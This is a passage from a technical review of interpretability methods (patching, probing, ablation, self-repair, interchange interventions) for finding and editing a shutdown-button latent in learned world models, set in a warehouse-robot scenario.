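The fitted editors failed for different reasons. On Crafter, LoReFT's edits to DIAMOND were mainly too small, since the reference correction also did little when the researchers shrank it to the same size. One editor for DreamerV3 pushed in the wrong direction, since its edits did harm while the reference correction helped at the same size. Many editors also transferred badly. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 had a smaller sustained gain on test episodes than on validation episodes, and 25 went from helping to doing harm. The researchers had only 8 to 18 training episodes or levels per task, so more data might produce better editors.

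This gap matters to an agent that must plan for a shutdown before anyone presses the button, because it can't compute the activation a real press would produce in the current scene. It could reuse an activation saved from an earlier press, but a whole activation also encodes the rest of the old scene. When Yao and colleagues patched DreamerV3 on Crafter with references from eight steps earlier, the immediate gain changed from 2.71 to −0.48 points and the sustained gain fell from 1.24 to 0.42. The warehouse engineer needs a subspace narrow enough to transfer information about the press without information about the old pallets and shelves.

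Training an edit on its later consequences sometimes helps. Yao and colleagues trained a version of LoReFT, called Delayed LoReFT, to improve the accuracy of the four predictions after the edit instead of the edited prediction. For DIAMOND, the sustained gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points on Cartpole but fell from 0.39 to −1.17 on CoinRun. Across the nine combinations, the delayed version beat the original in three at the moment of the edit, in five over the next eight steps, and in six over steps 17 to 24. An engineer who trains a shutdown edit this way has to measure its persistence on new episodes.

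### Which part of the state carries the edit

Yao and colleagues tested which component of the state carries an edit's effect forward. They made the edit as before, then, one step later, restored one component to its value in the unedited run. If the later gain disappears, that component was carrying the effect. The table shows the average gain over steps 9 to 24 after reference patching, for one task per model.

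| Model and task | Nothing restored | Newest frame or sampled latent restored | Older frames or memory restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DIAMOND, the newest generated frame carried nearly all of the effect. In DreamerV3, the deterministic recurrent state, a vector the model updates at every step, carried the effect. In STORM, the sampled latent and the transformer's stored history both contributed.

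Restoring one component creates a mixed state that might itself disturb the model. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with random edits of the same size for DreamerV3 on Cartpole and for STORM on Cartpole and Crafter. Restoring DreamerV3's recurrent state, or either component of STORM on Cartpole, removed clearly more of the gain from patching than of the effect of a random edit. On Crafter, the difference was uncertain for both STORM components. The researchers did not run this control for DIAMOND.

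These differences affect where an engineer should look for a shutdown latent. DIAMOND passes forward only its last four frames, so if a press leaves no visible trace in them, the model retains no record of it, and no edit to an internal activation can make it last. A lamp that stayed lit after a press would keep a record in the frames, but it would also be another correlate to separate from the press. In a model like DreamerV3, the engineer can write the press into the sampled latent but should look for a lasting record of it in the recurrent state one step later. In a model like STORM, the engineer should check both places.

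The part of the state that a probe reads best may not exist during a rollout. When Vakalis probed DreamerV3 for its current task variable, only the posterior distribution passed at all four training stages tested. The sampled latent and the recurrent state failed at every stage. DreamerV3 computes the posterior from the current observation, and a free rollout has no new observations. An engineer who edited the component with the best probe accuracy would therefore edit one that the model does not use when it plans. The failed probes do not contradict the restoration result, because a component can carry an edit's effects even if a linear probe cannot read a particular variable from it.

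### A small edit that lasted twelve steps

Patching replaces everything at one place in the network, but a shutdown edit should change only one variable. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether a much smaller edit could redirect a whole rollout. The study simulated two discs moving and sometimes colliding in a closed arena. Its recurrent model took noisy measurements of the discs as input and had a latent of 192 numbers. The edit had to change one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity.

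They first ran the model on pairs of histories that were identical until one velocity component changed. Each pair gave a difference between two latents. From 1,024 such differences they computed the few directions that accounted for most of the variation (by singular value decomposition), and fitted a linear map from the discs' current state and the requested change to a position along those directions. The edit is

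z* = z + U c

where z is the latent, the columns of U are the chosen directions, and c holds one coefficient per direction. At test time the map supplied c without access to the latent that a real velocity change would have produced. The model then ran for twelve steps without observations or further edits.

One or two directions were not enough, and four was the smallest number they tried that worked. They then trained three new models and repeated the procedure unchanged. The table gives the share of test cases in which the rollout met all their criteria.

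| New model | Rollouts without a collision | Rollouts with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three models passed, which met the standard set in advance. The third missed the required share for rollouts without a collision. Random edits of the same size failed in all three models, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong time did not reproduce the effect.

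The effect lasted even though it did not stay in the four directions. Liu and Chen fitted a linear approximation to one step of the model and found that only about 2 to 3 per cent of the edit's strength remained in the original subspace, while the rest had spread to other parts of the latent. Persistence therefore has to be measured in the model's predictions, because an engineer who reread only the edited directions a step later might wrongly conclude that the latent no longer encoded the press.

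A similar test of position edits failed because meeting its basic accuracy criterion was no evidence that an edit had any effect. Liu and Chen moved one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units and ran the same kind of rollout. The edited rollouts met the criterion in all three models, but so did rollouts with a random edit and rollouts with no edit. The test also could not distinguish edits aimed at the wrong disc from the intended ones.

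Their method could also be used to find a candidate shutdown latent, by subtracting the latents of unpressed episodes from those of their matched pressed twins and looking for a few directions that account for the differences. But the models in the velocity test had trained on paired trajectories with and without a velocity change, and a model trained on ordinary warehouse logs may have nothing comparable for the press. Liu and Chen also used noise-free dynamics, exact commands of zero and two objects, so twelve steps in their arena is weak evidence of how long an edit would last in a camera-based model of a warehouse.

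### When the model mispredicts the consequences

A shutdown edit can also fail because the model forecasts the consequences of a real press wrongly. Vakalis's audit of the simulated cheetah separates the possible faults with three gates, and a model has to pass each one before the next result is meaningful:

1. A probe can read the current variable, here the torso's speed, from the latent of a real state.
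2. Different actions produce different speeds in the simulator, and a probe can recover those differences from the latents of the real end states.
3. When the model predicts the same actions' effects in a rollout, the probe finds the right differences in the predicted latents.

A probe could read the current speed from the latents of the three cheetah models described earlier. These models also passed the second gate, with an R² of 0.13 to 0.20 for the real effects. For the predicted effects, R² was between −6.33 and −3.36. Predicting no effect would give an R² of zero, so even the best of the three models had more than four times the squared error of predicting no effect.

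Overall, the predicted latents changed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the change that affected speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A general measure of distance between predicted and real latents would have missed this fault, which is a reason to score power, motion and reward directly.

For the five cheetah models of another design, R² for the predicted effects was between −0.005 and 0.064, so they predicted almost no effect rather than a wrong one. On a task where a simulated finger spins an object, R² was below zero for one of three models and 0.29 and 0.37 for the other two. In all of these models, the predicted end states were still less accurate than the same probe's reading of the real end states.

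Vakalis changed actions in the environment rather than editing latents, so the audit doesn't show whether a latent edit would work. It does give a useful order for the warehouse tests. The engineer should first check that a probe can tell whether the power is on, then that the probe can detect the difference between pressed and unpressed episodes several steps later, and finally that the model predicts this difference after observing a real press. If the model fails the last check, a shutdown edit that fades is not evidence against the candidate latent.

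Accurate reward predictions cannot replace these checks. Vakalis also compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, another world model, on the cheetah task. The models that predicted the effects of actions less accurately generally earned less reward (rank correlation −0.90), but errors in predicting reward were small and almost the same at every size. The largest model predicted reward nearly as well as any of the others, but it had the worst error on the effects of actions and its performance collapsed.

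Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, describe a related fault called counterfactual collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same latent to two action sequences that look alike for a while but end differently. They measure how well the distance between two predicted latents predicts whether the outcomes differ. For five standard designs, the AUROC on two tasks was between 0.58 and 0.71. A model they trained to keep such futures apart scored 0.84 and 0.86. In the warehouse, pressed and unpressed episodes can look alike in this way while the robot is parked. If the model gives them the same latent during that time, it has no press variable to edit there.

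### Edits to a Sokoban agent's plan

Recurrent agents without an explicit world model can also carry information about the future. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a readable plan.

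The researchers then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. Depending on which of the agent's three layers they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of trials and pushed the box along the long route in 56.2 to 80.6 per cent. Adding random vectors of similar length produced the long route in 27.8 to 33.7 per cent of walking trials and 4.1 to 31.5 per cent of box-pushing trials.

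These results show that the decoded plan influences behaviour over many moves, but not that a single edit lasts. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, and repeated the direction edit until the agent had followed it. A shutdown agent could also rewrite "pressed" at every step of a rollout, which might be a practical fix if the model doesn't retain the value. If this worked, it would show that the model responds to the value each time, but the engineer would still not know whether the model can retain a press without the rewriting.

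In the same study, a probe that used only the activations at one square did almost as well as one that also used the neighbouring squares, which suggests that the agent kept information about a square at the matching place in its layers. If a world model preserves the layout of the camera picture in a similar way, the engineer can start by checking whether the latent at the button's position changes when an operator arrives without pressing it.

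*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identified 59 channels that held a Sokoban agent's plan, then stopped those channels from storing information across several time steps. The share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. The warehouse engineer can run a similar test by reversing the usual edit. One step after the model observes a real press, the engineer resets the candidate latent to "not pressed" and checks whether the predicted power comes back. If it stays off, the model is storing the shutdown somewhere else.

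### How long to run the rollout

The rollouts lasted five steps for Vakalis's cheetah, twelve for Liu and Chen's discs, and eight or twenty-four in *RolloutFaith*. None of these lengths can serve as a standard for the warehouse test, because a step may be a fraction of a second in one model and much longer in another. The test rollout should last at least as long as the longest one the planner uses. If the planner looks 30 seconds ahead and the model makes two predictions a second, that means at least 60 steps.

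Short tests can miss slow failures. Suppose the predicted power has a 2 per cent chance at each step of coming back on and staying on. After 8 steps the power is still off in 85 per cent of rollouts, but after 60 steps it is off in only 30 per cent.

The length of the test can also change which edit looks best. In *RolloutFaith*'s comparison of fitted editors, which included Delayed LoReFT, the best editor over eight steps differed from the best after one step in four of the nine combinations. The choice of later actions also affected the results. For STORM on Crafter, the sustained gain from patching was 2.24 points when the actions varied little and 4.81 when they varied more. The engineer should therefore plot the result at every step and repeat the test with several sequences of wheel commands.

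Some of those rollouts should continue until the correlates of the press are gone. In the real episode, the operator leaves, the alarm stops and the robot stays where it is. If the model predicts that the robot's power returns as soon as the operator walks away, the forecast depended on the operator's presence and not on a memory of the press.

The output must also remain measurable for the whole rollout. Yao and colleagues first planned to score the ball's position in the Atari game Breakout. Their detector found the ball in 86.4 per cent of DIAMOND's predicted frames, 5.1 per cent of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's, so they switched to CoinRun. A shutdown button is also small and may disappear from predicted frames, so its appearance can serve only as a secondary check.

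## When the tests disagree or find nothing

A candidate latent can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, writing "pressed" into it may make the model forecast a power cut, while erasing it during a real press leaves the forecast unchanged. Both results can be right, because the model may have a second way to forecast the cut.

### Two causes that are each enough

Suppose one latent, p, encodes the press and another, a, encodes the alarm. Each is 1 or 0, and the model forecasts a power cut if either is 1, which makes the forecast an OR gate. Erasing a latent here means setting it to 0.

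| Episode | No edit | Erase p | Erase a | Erase both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop (press and alarm) | cut | cut | cut | no cut |
| Press with the siren disconnected | cut | no cut | cut | no cut |
| False alarm | cut | cut | no cut | no cut |
| Ordinary work | no cut | no cut | no cut | no cut |

In an emergency stop, erasing either latent alone has no effect, but erasing both removes the forecast. An engineer who tested only emergency stops, one latent at a time, would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. The engineer can detect the use of p by testing a press without a siren, and the use of a by testing a false alarm. If both latents encoded the press itself, no episode could activate only one of them, so the engineer would have to erase both together.

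The gate also causes an error in the subagent that plans under do(button = unpressed). While the alarm is on, the model still predicts a power cut when p is set to 0, so this subagent plans for a shutdown it should ignore.

Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds that neither throw mattered. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. His throw has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if she had missed. A network component that takes over only when another fails is like Billy's rock in this second case.

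Mueller wrote that researchers had found preemption in large language models but no clear case of simultaneous overdetermination. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so removing one causes a measurable change. A yes-or-no forecast can hide this change, so the engineer should also record the probability the model assigns to a power cut.

Mueller recommends activating components that are off as well as removing those that are on. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generalises the asymmetry described earlier for networks with two copies of the press. Copying "unpressed" into a pressed run misses the inputs of an OR gate, and copying "pressed" into an unpressed run misses those of an AND gate, where the forecast needs both latents. Either direction finds latents whose effects add up. In the language models tested,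 OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were both necessary.

Tests can also find an effect at each step of a causal chain but none from the first variable to the last. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, changing the candidate latent may change a later latent, and changing that later latent may change the forecast, even though changing the candidate doesn't affect the forecast. The engineer therefore has to test the candidate's effect on the forecast directly.

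### How much language models compensate

Experiments on language models have measured self-repair, in which a network makes up for a missing component. They usually measure it in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. For middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which might otherwise have explained the repair.

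Removing a component can leave a network's output unchanged for at least two reasons. In one simple network, a later component always cancels what the first one writes, so the first has no influence. In another, a later component supplies the missing value only when the first fails. The engineer can tell the two networks apart by making the first component write "pressed" during an unpressed run, which changes the output only in the network with the backup.

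Compensation is less regular for smaller components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary training text. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes more than offset the removal. Part of the repair, possibly 30 per cent, came from the final normalisation step, which divides the latent by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the latent, so the division amplifies what remains. The engineer can prevent this side effect of the edit by holding the normalisation factor at its unedited value.

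The effect of erasure can also depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the name task on which Makelov and colleagues had tested GPT-2. In six Pythia models, they removed heads that retrieve the name, and compared the models where those heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the whole loss, while in the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 logits of the loss reached the output. The largest model still had useful backups, since preventing selected heads from responding in a similar test increased the damage by about 0.30 logits. A weak erasure effect in a small prototype of the warehouse model is therefore a poor guide to the effect in a larger version.

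These experiments leave open whether a backup switches on or an opposing force lets go. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the second explanation. Their four language models judged statements true or false, and one or two neurons in each carried about half of the verdict. They moved these neurons gradually from their normal value (λ = 1) to the value for the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict:

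E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the edited neurons, and γ is the slope. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 directions, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. A backup that switched on at some level of damage would bend the graph instead. In 52 of the 68 directions the slope was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights, because each opposes the edited neurons even in the unedited model. Damaging the neurons weakens this opposition, which looks like repair.

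This is good evidence for counterweights on that task, but it does not rule out backups elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one kind of question and chose directions that were linked to words about truth. On the name task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that their edit could reach followed the law, and the other three remain unexplained. The difference between a backup and a counterweight matters for the warehouse because a backup may hold a second record of the press that the engineer has to edit, whereas a counterweight only responds to the first. To tell them apart, the engineer can move the press latent in small steps and check whether the contributions of later components change steadily or jump.

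Finding a backup by erasing every pair of components quickly becomes expensive. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove the known components once and then score every other component u by

growth(u) = effect of erasing u after the removal − effect of erasing u in the intact model

In an emergency stop under the OR gate, the alarm latent's growth is 1 − 0 = 1 once p is removed, while the growth of a latent for the shelves is 0. For 200 components, the method takes 402 runs per episode, while testing all pairs takes 19,900. Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any measure that examines components one at a time in the intact model.

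They tested the method on the name task in GPT-2. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. The growth score picked out the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the score depended on which heads were missing, not just on the amount of damage.

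Some networks have no backup that such a search can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit for animacy from four models, repeated the original search, and found almost nothing. According to the paper, a backup could still exist if it were spread over many more connections or appeared only on other data.

### What an IIA of 80 per cent can mean

Redundancy is also one of several explanations for an intermediate IIA. Suppose that half the sources contain a press, half have an operator at the panel, and the two are independent. The alarm is on in 40 per cent of the bases. Three different models then give an IIA of about 80 per cent:

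- The forecast depends on a noisy press latent. Its value is B plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the model forecasts a cut above 0.5.
- The forecast depends on the press or the alarm, as in the OR gate, and the engineer swaps only the press latent.
- The forecast depends on a bundle of press and operator. Its value is 0.7B + 0.3O plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.39, and the threshold is again 0.5.

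| Pairs | Noisy press | Press or alarm | Bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Alarm off in the base | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Alarm on in the base, press in the source | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Alarm on in the base, no press in the source | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Press and operator agree in the source | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Press and operator disagree in the source | 80% | 80% | 70% |

The noisy latent fails equally often in every kind of episode, but its failures depend on the source. The swap copies the source's noise along with its press, so if a swap from one source fails with one base, it fails with all of them. In the OR gate, the failures depend on the base's alarm. If the second latent were another copy of the press, the failures would depend on the base's press.

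The bundle does worse when the press and the operator disagree. Without noise, it would score 100 per cent in every row, since 0.7 is above the threshold and 0.3 is below it. Only a selectivity check would then show that the swap also transfers information about the operator.

Small samples can produce similar differences by chance. By the Hoeffding formula, the engineer needs 289 independent pairs per cell to measure all eight cells of the factorial design to within 10 points, with at most a 5 per cent chance that one or more of the intervals are wrong. The choice of score can also change the result. In one of Asiaee's tests of a compressed image classifier, fidelity was 67.4 per cent when he counted changed answers and 57.8 per cent when he measured the distance between the output distributions. The engineer should use the same score for every cell.

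### Letting the swaps sort the episodes

A breakdown by cell works only if the engineer has thought of the right variables. With the grouping method of Li and colleagues, the engineer sorts the inputs first and looks for an explanation afterwards. The method links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. It starts a group from a well-connected input and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely linked. It then sets that group aside and looks for another among the remaining inputs.

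They tried this on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model that read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. They hypothesised that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24 per cent of pairs were linked, but the well-connected group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last. IIA was 90 per cent on new inputs selected by a classifier trained to predict the group from position alone, and 98 per cent on those selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features. The hypothesis was therefore nearly right for the ends of the list and wrong for the middle, which a single average would not have shown.

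Their second example shows that a high IIA within a group can be misleading. They trained a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B to encode the language spoken in a city, and its IIA was only 14.3 per cent. Sorting produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. But swapping the subspace between two cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect would also score well within these groups.

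The same thing would happen with an unused latent in the warehouse. Swapping it never changes the forecast, so the pressed episodes form one perfect group and the unpressed episodes form another. A group is evidence for a press latent only if it contains both pressed and unpressed episodes. A latent that makes the forecast follow the operator rather than the press links all the episodes in which the two agree, but none of the separating episodes.

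Because swaps must succeed in both directions, the test produces the same groups for one of two redundant copies as for an unused latent. The one-way results can distinguish them if the copies feed an OR gate, since writing "pressed" then succeeds for a redundant copy but fails for an unused latent. Swapping every pair also takes a lot of compute, since 400 episodes require 159,600 swaps.

### Patterns of results

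The next table shows the results expected from simple models when half the runs contain a press, so a swap with no effect has an IIA of 50 per cent. The probe reads only the candidate latent, and the source in each separating pair is a separating episode.

| Candidate | Probe accuracy on separating episodes | Erasure effect | IIA on ordinary pairs | IIA on separating pairs | Selectivity | Persistence |
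|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press variable | high | large | high | high | high | whole rollout |
| Unused correlate | near 0 | none | 50% | 50% | low | no effect to persist |
| Used correlate | near 0 | large | high | near 0 | low | may end when the correlate does |
| Redundant copies, one edited | high | little or none | about 75% | about 75% | high | the other copy may undo the edit |
| Bundle of press and correlate | intermediate | large | high | lower | low | may weaken when the correlate ends |
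| Artefact of the search | unpredictable | usually small | high | often lower | unpredictable | often brief |

Both a press variable and a latent for "the power is about to go off" pass every test. Before accepting the candidate, the engineer should run the circuit-breaker episodes and then repeat the main tests on new episodes.

If the probe's direction encodes a correlate that the model doesn't use, the direction is a product of the probe's training data. The engineer can discard it, fit a new one to balanced episodes, and try earlier and later layers in case the model uses a representation of the press there.

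If the model uses the operator's presence as a correlate of shutdown, a better search for a shutdown representation won't help, because the forecast depends on the operator. Even unedited, the model will make the same mistakes in episodes that separate the press from the operator's presence. It needs further training on data in which the press varies while the operator's presence stays the same.

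If the model has redundant copies of the representation, the engineer needs a conditional search to find them. The engineer sets the known copy to "unpressed" during real presses, ranks the other components by how much their effects grow, and then edits all the copies together. The joint edit has to go through all the tests again, since a larger subspace is more likely to include a correlate.

In a bundle, the edited subspace encodes both the press and the operator. A second search within that subspace, trained on balanced episodes, may find a separate direction for each. If the two directions overlap too much to edit separately, the engineer can look for a layer where they overlap less.

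An artefact has a high IIA because the search found a way to force the output. The engineer should run the earlier checks for manufactured subspaces on the candidate, such as repeating the search on a network with random weights, and reject the candidate if it fails.

Real results will often fall between these rows. When they do, IIA on separating pairs should get the most weight, provided the candidate has passed the checks for artefacts. If a probe reads the press poorly but swaps with separating sources succeed, the model may store the press in a form the probe can't read, and the swaps are the better guide to what the forecast uses. If erasure does great damage but swaps stay at 50 per cent, the erasure has probably disturbed the model in some general way. A comparison with random erasures can confirm this.

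When every candidate fails, the engineer can replace the whole latent with one from a separating episode. If the forecast then matches whether the button was pressed in that episode, the latent contains the information but the search missed it, perhaps because it is spread across several places or encoded nonlinearly. If the forecast matches whether the operator was present, or doesn't change, a finer search of that latent is unlikely to help. The engineer should then check whether the unedited model forecasts a power cut when the button is pressed with nobody at the panel. If it doesn't, the model has probably never learned to use the press.
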